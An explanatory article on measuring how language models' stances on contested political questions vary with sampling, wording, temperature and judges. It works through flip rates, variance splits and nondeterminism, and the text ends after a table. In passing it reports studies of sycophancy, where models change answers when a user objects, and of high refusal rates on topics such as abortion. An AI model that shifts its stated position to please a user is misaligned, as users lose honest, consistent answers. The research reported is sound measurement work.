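# How often language models change their position on contested political questions, and what follows from it

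## How a language model comes to state a political position

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about politics. On many political questions, a model may support a policy in one reply and oppose it in the next, because it chooses words partly at random, the question was worded differently, or the earlier conversation was different.

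If someone asked a model five times, in identical words and in a new conversation each time, whether it agrees that event organisers should be able to ask for a vaccination certificate at the door, its answers might differ. It might agree in three replies, on the ground that organisers owe their guests protection, and disagree in one, because the check would shut people out of public life over a private medical choice. In the fifth, it might set out both positions without taking either. These replies are invented, but the proposal is one of 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites that Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used to test four models in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*.

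A voter who asks once gets one of these replies, with no sign that the next might take the opposite position. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have used a chatbot for information when deciding how to vote.

### From the next word to a position

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, including any instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's question and any of the answer already written. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred draws. A setting called temperature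 controls how often the software draws tokens other than the most likely one.

The process is easiest to follow when the whole answer is one token. Huang and colleagues asked for a digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and drew 30 answers to each prompt. If a model put 60% of its probability on 5, 15% on 4 and 25% on 3, it would slightly agree in about 18 of the 30 answers, be neutral in four or five, and slightly disagree in seven or eight. Each answer is a separate draw from the same probabilities, and the model does not change between draws.

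In a longer answer, a randomly sampled token near the beginning may determine which side the model takes. Once the answer opens with "Yes", the model samples every later token as a continuation of that opening, so arguments against the proposal become less likely. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer that the user reads, but they sample that reasoning in the same way, so it can also start by favoring either side.

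Huang and colleagues also looked for where a position forms within the stack of layers that a model uses to process text. They ran the model on a statement and on a reworded version, then copied internal values from the first run into the second at the last point before the answer. Copying values from the middle-to-late layers best restored the original spread of answers. The model's lean towards one side is therefore largely present before it generates the first token of its answer.

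### What training contributes

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In initial training, developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to reduce its errors. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training text of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose data is public. On average, about 5.4% of the documents from initial training leaned politically left or right, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The documents' stances on eight policy areas correlated with the models' stances, with an average correlation of 0.88.

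The model score ran from −1 to 1, and a value near zero meant that the model swung between agreeing and disagreeing. On law and order, most of the data sets leaned only weakly either way, and so did most of the models. A model that has learned from people on both sides can presumably continue a text on either side. But each correlation between the data sets' leanings and the models' rests on only eight policy areas, and a correlation cannot show that changing the training text would change the answers.

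*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) shows that further training on partisan news and social media posts can shift a language model's political position, at least for small models. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 to 10, a large shift in the liberal direction. Most of the other shifts were small.

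Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference training, which favours the kinds of answer that people or other models have rated higher. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both steps. They put 550 value-laden questions to each model at intervals during training, collected five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o label each answer as support, neutral or oppose.

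The example answers used in training had the largest effect on the model's stances. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, most of it within the first tenth of the training. When the same starting model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, that probability hardly changed, and the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Preference training afterwards had little effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data sets take nearly the same stances and so give the model only a weak signal to change its own. When Bhatia and colleagues built a data set in which the two kinds of answer took different stances, preference training could shift the model's stances.

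These results can be reconciled with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage and that post-training mainly strengthened that lean. The two groups summarised the answers differently. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each statement and combined agreement and disagreement into a single score for each policy area. Bhatia and colleagues kept separate averages for support, neutral and oppose, so a rise in neutral answers is visible. Both findings fit if initial training strongly influences the direction of a model's lean and post-training strongly influences how often the model expresses it.

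Developers use the second stage, together with standing instructions called a system prompt, to keep their assistants from taking sides. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks for balanced information, neutral terms and no unsolicited political opinions. It allows businesses that build on Claude to change these defaults. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also sets objectivity as the default and does not want its models to steer users towards an agenda. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards answers that better match a written list of traits, one of which is to avoid strong partisan stances where reasonable people disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that its system prompt is not foolproof and that results can vary when it repeats an evaluation.

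### Flips and lesser changes

A stance is the side a response takes on a question, which can be support, oppose or neutral, sometimes with degrees in between. A contested question is one on which informed citizens disagree because of their values and not only about facts. Bhatia and colleagues contrast the question of whether to stop immigration with the question of what the current immigration rate is. If a model gives two different figures for the rate, at least one is wrong, but if it gives two different answers on whether to stop immigration, statistics alone can't establish which is mistaken.

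Researchers either make the model pick from a list of answers (forced choice) or let it answer freely (open text) and have a person or another model score the stance. A run is one generation, produced without access to earlier ones.

A flip is a change from one side of neutral to the other. On the seven-point scale, a move from 5 to 3 is a flip. A move from 7 to 5 covers the same distance but is only a softening, since both answers agree with the statement. A move from 5 to 4 needs to be counted separately, because the model has stopped taking a side without switching to the other one.

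Some responses can't be placed on the scale because the model refuses to answer or surveys the arguments without choosing a position. Such a survey differs from picking the midpoint, although a scorer may well label both as neutral. These responses are common enough to affect the results. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put questions from national election surveys to ten models and asked for a rating on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating on only 48% of the basic survey questions. In most of the failures the researchers describe, it wrote an overview of the issue without giving a rating, and allowing it a longer answer did not help. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the prompts that included a description of the user, and 72% of those about abortion, before the researchers retried the refused prompts.

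The *Whose Side Are You On?* benchmark (2026) compares the stances that models express when different prompts ask about the same political post. Some of the mismatched responses cited a lack of context, some avoided a stance, and others dealt with a side issue. The paper concludes that disagreement between prompts need not mean that the underlying stance is unstable. Counting these responses as changes of position would exaggerate the instability. Leaving them out without reporting it would also mislead, because a user who gets an argument on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday has still been treated inconsistently.

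### Three sources of change

A model's position can change through random sampling, through wording, and through order or earlier context.

With random sampling, the model receives the same text each time and only the random draws differ, as in the example of the five replies.

Rewording a prompt changes the probabilities the model computes before it samples an answer. The rewording can be as slight as a shift in grammar, for instance from "organisers should be able to request a certificate" to "what organisers should be able to request is a certificate". It can also be the choice of a politically charged term.

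Order and earlier context include the sequence of the answer options, the questions that came before, the conversation so far, and anything the user has revealed about themselves. They also include the model's own previous answers, which are part of the text from which it predicts the next one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traces effects of this kind to the internal workings of models, and reports that they can differ between models, post-training releases and system prompts.

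Strictly speaking, only random sampling produces run-to-run variation, because the input stays the same only in that case. If the software always takes the most likely token, variation between identical prompts nearly disappears, but a reworded question can still get the opposite answer. For the smallest Gemma model that Huang and colleagues tested, two runs of one prompt typically differed by 0.24 to 0.42 points on the seven-point scale, while two wordings with the same meaning differed by 0.63 to 1.23 points.

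The wording of a question, the conversation before it and random sampling can all affect the reply a user receives. Two neighbours, for example, might ask the same assistant about vaccination certificates at events. One writes "vaccine passports" after a conversation about civil liberties, the other writes "proof of vaccination" after asking about flu in care homes, and each receives one randomly sampled reply. If the replies conflict, neither neighbour can tell which of the three caused the difference. A researcher can find out by varying one while holding the other two fixed.

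### From a fixed leaning to a changeable one

Early studies mostly measured where a model stands. Feng and colleagues placed 14 language models on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that yields one economic and one social score, and found models in all four quadrants. For models that generate text, they collected responses from ten random starting points, scored each with an automatic stance detector, discarded the unclear ones and averaged the rest. In an appendix, they reworded the prompts and paraphrased the statements for four of the models, and called the models' opinions "moderately stable". Averaging suits a study of leanings, but it hides changes of position, because a model that agrees five times and disagrees five times gets the same score as one that is neutral ten times.

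Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models' results on the Political Compass Test depend on how the researcher asks the questions. Research then turned to whether a model's political leaning persists when the prompt changes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested a wider range of changes, varying the phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer labels, the order of the options and the wording of assigned personas, and found that each noticeably moved models' compass positions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues conclude that a model's political stance depends on the interaction with the user and is not a fixed property of the model.

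Other results point to more stability. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions under several phrasings of the prompt. Smaller models occasionally switched between for and against, larger ones such as GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did, and the models' overall ideological profiles stayed the same. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a direct question with four other ways of prompting. No model changed its position on the blockade of Qatar under any of them, but some did on other issues, and Mistral's model changed the most. A few switched votes among many barely shift an average, so a model's overall profile can stay the same even when a user asking about one particular motion would get a different answer depending on the phrasing.

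## Measuring how often a position changes

An average can hide changes of side, so researchers who study instability count the changes or measure how widely the answers spread. The same answers can look steady on one measure but not on another. For most measures, researchers first turn each answer into a number, for example on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral.

### Flips between two prompts

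To compare two prompts, such as two wordings of one question, researchers pair up the answers and calculate a flip rate:

flip rate = pairs with one answer on each side of neutral ÷ all pairs compared

For example, a researcher might ask a model 20 questions, each in two wordings. If, on three questions, the model supports the proposal in one wording and opposes it in the other, the flip rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. If, on four more questions, the model takes a side in only one of the wordings, the researcher separately reports a 20% rate of moves to or from neutral.

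Some of these flips may come from random sampling rather than the wording. If a model supports a proposal in 80% of runs and opposes it in 20%, regardless of the wording, its answers to two different wordings will still disagree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). A researcher can account for this by also comparing two runs of the same wording and checking how far the flip rate between wordings exceeds the flip rate within one.

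In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used such a baseline to study how eleven models respond when a user disputes their answer. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, and counted only how much more often the answer changed when the objection was included. Even without the objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in about 26% of replays in one setting.

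### Repeated runs of one prompt

When the prompt stays the same, the simplest measure is the chance that two runs disagree, so that two people asking the same question get opposite answers. If a model supports a proposal with probability p and otherwise opposes it, this chance is 2p(1 − p). It is 50% when p is 0.5, 42% when p is 0.7, 18% when p is 0.9 and 2% when p is 0.99.

If the model is sometimes neutral, the chance of a flip is 2 × (share supporting) × (share opposing). With only a few runs, counting pairs directly is more accurate. Of the five invented replies about vaccination certificates, three agreed, one disagreed and one took neither side. Five replies make ten pairs, and three of those pair an agreeing reply with the disagreeing one, so the estimate is 30%. The formula would give 24%, which is too low because it also pairs each reply with itself.

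The value of p also shows how close a model is to an even split on a question. The margin, |2p − 1|, is 0 when the runs split evenly and 1 when they all agree. Huang and Zhang use 1 − |2p − 1| to score how close a question is to the point where the model would switch positions.

The contradiction rate is the share of prompts that get answers on both sides of neutral when repeated word for word. If a researcher asks 50 questions five times each, and six of them get at least one answer for the proposal and at least one against, the contradiction rate is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%. The rate rises with the number of runs. If a model never answers neutrally and supports a proposal with probability p, the chance that k runs include both sides is 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.9, that is 18% for two runs, 41% for five and 89% for 21. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different contradiction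 rates just because one used more runs. The chance that two runs disagree doesn't depend on the number of runs, and more runs make the estimate of it more precise.

Some studies also report the range, which is the highest score among the runs minus the lowest, averaged over prompts. The range also tends to grow with the number of runs, and it does not depend on where neutral lies. The following invented answers on the seven-point scale show how the range and the contradiction rate can give different results.

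| Question | Five answers | Range | Both sides of neutral? | Pairs of runs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 6, 4, 4 | 3 | No | 0 of 10 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 2 | Yes | 4 of 10 |

Question A has the wider range, but no user would see the model argue for opposite sides, whereas on Question B one user in five would get the opposite answer from the rest. The same thing happens in real data. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 27B had a wider average range on one set of prompts than on another (1.71 points against 1.49) but a lower contradiction rate (10.9% against 17.0%).

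### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A flip rate registers only whether an answer crossed neutral. To register smaller shifts as well, researchers compare the full distribution of answers to one prompt with the full distribution for another. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, did this for about 8,000 questions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two answer distributions P and Q, the calculation starts from their average, M = ½(P + Q), and measures how far each lies from it:

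JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) is the sum, over all possible answers, of P(answer) × log₂[P(answer) ÷ M(answer)]. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

Suppose a model supports a proposal in 80% of runs under wording P and 40% under wording Q, and opposes it in the rest. The average distribution, M, is 60% support and 40% opposition. KL(P, M) is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.132. The same calculation for Q gives about 0.117. The divergence is the average of these two values, about 0.12.

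To compare more than two distributions, such as the answers to six paraphrases, Moore and colleagues find the central distribution with the smallest average divergence from all of them and report that average. A complete switch from support to opposition scores only about 0.46 with this method, so its values can't be compared with those from the two-way formula.

An example in Sun and Zhang (2026), *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, shows that a model's choice can flip when its probabilities have barely changed, and stay the same when they have changed a lot. A model chooses between two brands of nappies, and the software always outputs the more probable one. After a price cut, the probability of the cheaper brand rises from 0.49 to 0.51, which flips the choice even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0003. If the probability had risen from 0.01 to 0.49 instead, the divergence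 would have been about 0.27, but the choice would have stayed the same. Flips are therefore the relevant measure for someone who wants to know what a user will read, but they would mislead someone studying how strongly the price affects the model.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers on the scale. If a model answers 7 every time under one wording and 6 every time under the other, the divergence is 1, the same as for a move from 7 to 1. Huang and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 1 for a move from 7 to 6 and 6 for a move from 7 to 1.

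### How many runs are enough

Five identical answers in a row are weak evidence that a model's position is stable. If the minority answer has probability m, the chance that n runs all give the majority answer is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual one-sided 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For five runs the limit is 45%, so a model that takes the other side almost half the time could still give five identical answers.

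| Runs | Largest minority share compatible with full agreement | Chance of seeing a 10% minority at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 21 | 13% | 89% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99% |

Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each of 240 short moral scenarios. They point out that even when all 21 agree, the model could still give a different answer up to 13% of the time. An answer that a model gives 10% of the time is more likely to be absent from five runs, a common number in this research, than to appear in them.

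These limits apply to a single question. An average over many questions needs far fewer runs of each, because errors on individual questions partly cancel out. Two runs on each of 1,000 questions give a good estimate of how often a model's position changes between runs overall, though they can't show which questions are unstable. The number of questions then limits the precision. If the position changes in 10% of 115 pairs of runs, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%, and it is wider if positions on questions about the same topic tend to change together.

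Researchers need fewer runs if the software lets them read the model's probabilities directly, because a probability carries more information than a single choice. Sun and Zhang prove that the average probability of a choice, measured at the token that settles it, equals the share of runs in which the model makes that choice, provided that the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In their study of simulated shoppers, this method needed up to 20 times less computation.

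If the model answers immediately with a single digit, the token probabilities from one run give the whole distribution of answers. If it writes a paragraph of reasoning first, that reasoning may already have determined the answer. The probability of a given answer at the final token will then be close to 0 or 1 in each run and will differ between runs, so the researcher needs nearly as many runs as when counting answers.

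### Splitting the variation into its sources

A researcher who has asked about several issues, in several wordings, several times each, can work out how much of the variation comes from each source. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, set out a method for this based on variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. In the terms used for political questions:

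total variance = variance between issues + wording variance + sampling variance

The invented scores below are on the seven-point scale and cover two issues, each asked in two wordings, with four runs per wording. For simplicity, these 16 scores stand for every answer the model would ever give.

| Issue | Wording | Four runs | Average | Variance of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination certificates | A | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |
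| Vaccination certificates | B | 7, 5, 5, 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Higher fuel tax | A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Higher fuel tax | B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

Sampling variance is the average of the last column, (0 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

Wording variance measures how much the averages for different wordings of the same issue differ. The two wordings of the vaccination certificate question have averages of 7 and 5. Each is one point from the issue's average of 6, so their variance is 1. The two wordings of the fuel tax question have the same average, so their variance is 0. The wording variance across both issues is the mean of these two values, 0.5.

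The variance between issues comes from the issue averages, 6 and 2. Each is two points from the overall average of 4, so the variance is 2², or 4.

The three parts add up to 5, which is also the variance of all 16 scores. Differences between issues account for 80% of the variance, and wording and sampling for 10% each. Huang and colleagues convert a part to points on the scale by doubling it and taking the square root. The result is the typical difference between two scores that differ only in that respect. Here two wordings typically differ by one point, and so do two runs.

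A model with steady views will support some proposals and oppose others, so a large variance between issues doesn't indicate instability. Its wording variance should be close to zero, as long as the wordings mean the same thing. Kunievsky and Evans produced their paraphrases by translating each prompt through a chain of languages and back into English. Two people checked 200 of the paraphrases; one judged that 95% kept the original purpose, and the other 91%. When a paraphrase changes the meaning, the method counts a reasonable change of answer as wording variance.

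The percentages can mislead without the variances behind them. Kunievsky and Evans tested their method on everyday estimation tasks, and asked a small Llama model how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at various times. Wording accounted for only 4% of the variance in its answers, while random sampling accounted for 93%. The answers varied so much from one sample to the next that no other source could account for a large share.

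The split is also an average over prompts. In the invented table, all the sampling variance comes from one of the four prompts. A user who asks about vaccination certificates in wording B has a one in four chance of being told the opposite of what most others hear, and the "10% sampling variance" figure doesn't show this. Variance also doesn't distinguish between a softened position and a reversed one when the shift is the same size, so researchers who want to measure changes of side also need a flip rate or contradiction rate.

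Real studies estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs, which inflates the estimate of wording variance. The average of n runs has a random error with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the sampling variance. If σ² is 1 and each wording gets five runs, the averages will have a variance of about 0.2 even if the wording makes no difference, and a simple calculation will count that 0.2 as wording variance. Kunievsky and Evans advise at least 20 to 30 responses for most prompts if researchers use the simple calculation. They instead fit a statistical model that estimates all three parts together and allows for the noise in each average. With this model, the results barely changed when they cut the number of responses from 25 to five, and the average wording share went from 15.7% to 15.8%. *Brittlebench* (2026) derives the same three-part split for tests of model performance. Under a simplifying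 assumption, it reduces the split to two parts, the difficulty of each item and sensitivity to the prompt, and shows that this version matches a similar kind of statistical model.

Support, neutral and oppose are categories, and refusal has no natural place on a numerical scale. For such answers, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. The wording part is then how much easier the answer is to predict when the wording is known as well as the issue. For one issue with two equally common wordings, this equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two wordings' answer distributions.

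Other studies divide the variation differently. *Navigating the digital spectrum* separates the spread in a model's own answer probabilities from the variation between prompts. It then splits the variation between prompts into a part explained by known changes, such as language and phrasing, and an unexplained remainder. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one standard prompt ten times to measure variation from sampling, and 30 variants of it at temperature 0 to measure variation from wording. When fewer than two of the ten runs give a valid answer, the study marks the sampling variance as undefined, because recording it as zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

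### Why a hesitant model can look steady

Many studies leave unclear answers out of the flip rate because, if a model's average score is barely above neutral for one wording and barely below it for the other, the difference may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues rescale their scores to run from −1 to 1 and calculate a 95% interval for the average of the 30 answers to each prompt. They count the model as taking a side only if the whole interval lies outside the band from −0.1 to 0.1. They include a pair in the flip rate only if the model takes a side on both versions of the statement.

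Flip rates are hard to compare between models that take clear sides on different numbers of pairs. Suppose one model takes a clear side on both versions in all 100 pairs and flips on 10, for a flip rate of 10%. Another does so in only 40 pairs and flips on two, for a rate of 5%. The second model looks twice as steady, but its rate leaves out the 60 pairs where it didn't take a clear side on both versions.

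In Huang and colleagues' results, the larger models flipped less when they took a side, but they also took a side less often. The smaller Gemma model took a clear side on nearly every prompt, and its flip rates ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% depending on the kind of rewording. The larger one took a clear side on slightly more than half, and its flip rates ranged from 0% to 19.0%. The Qwen models differed by size in the same way.

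A neutral average can come from a model that answers 4 in all 30 runs or from one that answers 7 in 15 runs and 1 in the other 15. The rule excludes both, although the second model contradicts itself in half of all pairs of runs and the first never does. Sampling variance distinguishes the two cases. It was small for both of the larger models in Huang and colleagues' data, which suggests that most of those models' unclear answers really were close to neutral. Readers can check this only if a study reports, along with its flip rate, the share of pairs that the rate covers and some measure of the spread of the runs behind the unclear averages.

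### A full design: POLI-SHIFT

POLI-SHIFT, a data set and method from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, combines most of these measures in one study. It covers ten models, seven with downloadable weights and three closed. Its ten topics include immigration, abortion, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, and its questions concern the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Not every topic applies to all three countries (gun control appears only for the United States), so there are 23 combinations of topic and country.

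The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. Their baseline is a set of questions from national election surveys, asked without any added political signal. They then test whether answers change with loaded terms, built-in premises, and descriptions of the user that vary in political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

For loaded terms, each combination of topic and country has five matched pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks whether the UK should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", while the second refers to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Both prompts concern the same policy, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues can calculate a flip rate for these 115 pairs. For prompts with opposing premises, they compare only average scores, because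 those prompts make different claims and a model can agree with one and disagree with the other without changing its position.

The researchers run each prompt about terms or premises five times in each of two formats, a forced choice on a five-point scale and open text of at most 50 words, for a total of 4,600 answers per model. All runs use the model's default temperature. The repeats let the researchers calculate a range and a contradiction rate for identical prompts, and so compare the effect of loaded terms with ordinary run-to-run variation. Five repeats are too few to establish that a model's answers to any single prompt are stable, but 230 prompts for each treatment and format are enough to compare models.

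Open-text answers need a judge to score their stance. Three models, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout, each score every answer from 1 to 5 without being told which model wrote it or which kind of prompt it came from. The final score is the median of the three. All three judges are among the ten models under test, so some of the answers each one scores are its own.

For the seven open-weight models, each pair of judges agreed on the category (for, neutral or against) for 70% to 78% of answers. For the three closed models, agreement fell to between 40% and 58%. Three members of the research team also scored 200 of the open-weight models' answers. Their median score was within one point of the judges' median for 95% of these answers, and in the same category for 80.5%. The three people agreed with one another on the category for about 76% of answers, compared with 79% for the model judges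 on the same answers. One person chose neutral more often than the other two, apparently for answers that hedged. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the answers often don't have one obviously correct score.

### How a scoring error can pass for a flip

The average effect of loaded terms hardly depends on the judge. Using one judge instead of the median across judges changed the estimated effects of terms and premises by 0.09 points on average. The flip rate depends more on which judge is used.

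| Who scores the open text | Flip rate, seven open-weight models | Flip rate, three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of three judges | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B alone | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Command A alone | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 20.5% | 11.3% |

The answers are the same in every row. A study that used Llama 4 Scout as its only judge would have reported more than twice as many flips as one that used Command A, and almost 20 times as many for the closed models. The closed models flip less often whichever judge scores them, so that finding is more reliable than any individual rate.

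Flip rates are this sensitive because they depend on a threshold. If two judges differ by one point on an answer, the average changes very little, but that one point may determine whether the answer counts as neutral or opposed.

Random judging errors can produce false flips. If a judge puts 5% of answers on the wrong side of neutral, two answers with the same stance will receive opposite scores in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. That is about as high as POLI-SHIFT's main figure for the open-weight models. If three judges each have this error rate and their errors are independent, their median score is wrong only when at least two of them misjudge the same answer. This happens in 0.7% of cases, and false flips drop to about 1.4%. If the judges tend to misread the same answers, taking the median helps much less.

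Random errors of this kind can't explain much of the POLI-SHIFT result, because they would produce flips equally often in both directions. Across all ten models, the median scores flipped towards the side associated with the loaded term in 7.2% of pairs and away from it in 0.3%. Even with Llama 4 Scout as the only judge, the figures were 17.7% and 1.0%.

A judge can also exaggerate a real change. If a loaded term moves a model from support to neutral and the judge reads the neutral answer as mild opposition, the pair counts as a flip in the expected direction, even though the model did not take the opposite position. A judge that seldom uses the midpoint would make many such errors, which would fit Llama 4 Scout's high rate. The wording of the answer might mislead a judge in the same direction. An answer that repeats "the Kiev regime" from the prompt may sound more hostile to Ukraine than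 its argument is, even if the judge never sees the prompt.

Judges also disagree on subjects outside politics. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same calls on a range of qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the calls, and for integrity it was 13%. The rest came from differences between the models, or from how a particular model scored a particular call.

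Researchers can estimate how much of the measured change comes from the scoring by having several judges score the same texts and having people read the pairs that appear to flip. Forced-choice questions need no judge, but the model may answer them differently than it would in open text. For POLI-SHIFT, the human readers' scores support the judges' median on the open-weight models. The open-text flip rates for Claude, GPT and Gemini are the least certain figures in the study, because the judges agreed least on these closed models and none of the 200 answers that people read came from them.

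## Asking the identical prompt again

If a model gives different answers to exactly the same text, the cause may be random sampling or small variations in the calculation. If days or weeks have passed, the developer may also have changed the model.

### How temperature spreads the answers

At each step, a model assigns a score to every token that could come next. The software divides the scores by the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose that only two answers are possible, "agree" and "disagree", and that "agree" has the higher score by an amount d. The probability of "agree" is then

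p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With a lead of d = 1 and a temperature of 1, p is 0.73, so two runs disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). At a temperature of 0.5, p rises to 0.88, and two runs disagree 21% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds, in this case from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1.

The table gives the share of pairs of runs that disagree for three different leads.

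| Lead of one answer (d) | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 39% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

If the two answers are nearly tied, repeated runs will still often disagree after a large cut in temperature. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so a lead of 0.01 should produce the same answer every time, just as a lead of 10 would. Ten identical answers at temperature zero are therefore no evidence that the model strongly favours that answer.

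Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how temperature affects answers to general-knowledge questions with four options. They put each question to each model ten times and counted the questions on which at least nine of the ten answers matched. For Llama 3 8B, a small model without assistant training, the share was 53% at a temperature of 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. For the version with assistant training, it was 79%, 62% and 50%. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, it fell only from 98% to 94%. The questions had correct answers, so these figures can't be applied to political questions, but they show that the same temperature can make one model's answers vary widely and barely affect another's.

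### How an early word can commit the rest of the answer

The formula describes a single choice between two tokens. In a free-form answer, each choice also affects later ones, so differences in the opening sentence can cause much of the disagreement between runs.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The model opens with a sentence about air quality in 60% of runs and one about the cost to low-paid drivers in 40%. It supports the charge in 90% of runs with the first opening and opposes it in 90% of runs with the second. Overall, it supports the charge in 58% of runs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so two runs disagree 49% of the time. Two runs with the same opening disagree only 18% of the time. Most of the disagreement in this example therefore comes from the opening sentence, although neither opening takes a side.

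Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can have the same effect. Long reasoning could also have the opposite effect, because it gives the model room to raise considerations that a chance opening left out. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question and may differ between models.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Identical prompts often produce different text even with random sampling switched off, because the model's scores for possible next words can differ slightly from one run to the next.

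Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds very many numbers for each token, and small rounding differences reach the final scores.

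*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changing order mainly to the load on the server. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its size changes with the number of people using the service. The software may split up its sums differently for a batch of eight than for a batch of 50, so the answer one user gets can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Another common explanation is that a graphics chip runs many calculations in parallel and combines the results in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines argues that this is not the main cause. According to Willison (2025), who summarised the work on his blog, a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions that depend on which calculation finishes first.

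These rounding differences are tiny, and the same token usually still has the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The two runs then continue from different texts and can reach different conclusions. This is more likely to happen in a long answer than in a single-digit one, because a long answer contains more near-ties.

Thinking Machines' remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. The company published code for it with the analysis. By March 2026, Morph, which offers AI code-editing tools, was promoting repeatable output as a feature for live products. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, compared with a 100% match under batch-invariant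 computation. It puts the overhead of full repeatability at about 34%.

Only the company that runs the servers can adopt this method. It also leaves the scores just as close together, so a slightly different question may still produce the opposite answer.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much variation remains at temperature zero. Two OpenAI models judged which of two good answers was better for 29 nonpolitical tasks, in areas such as writing, coding and ethics. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, not the share of pairs of runs that disagree.

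| Judge model | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

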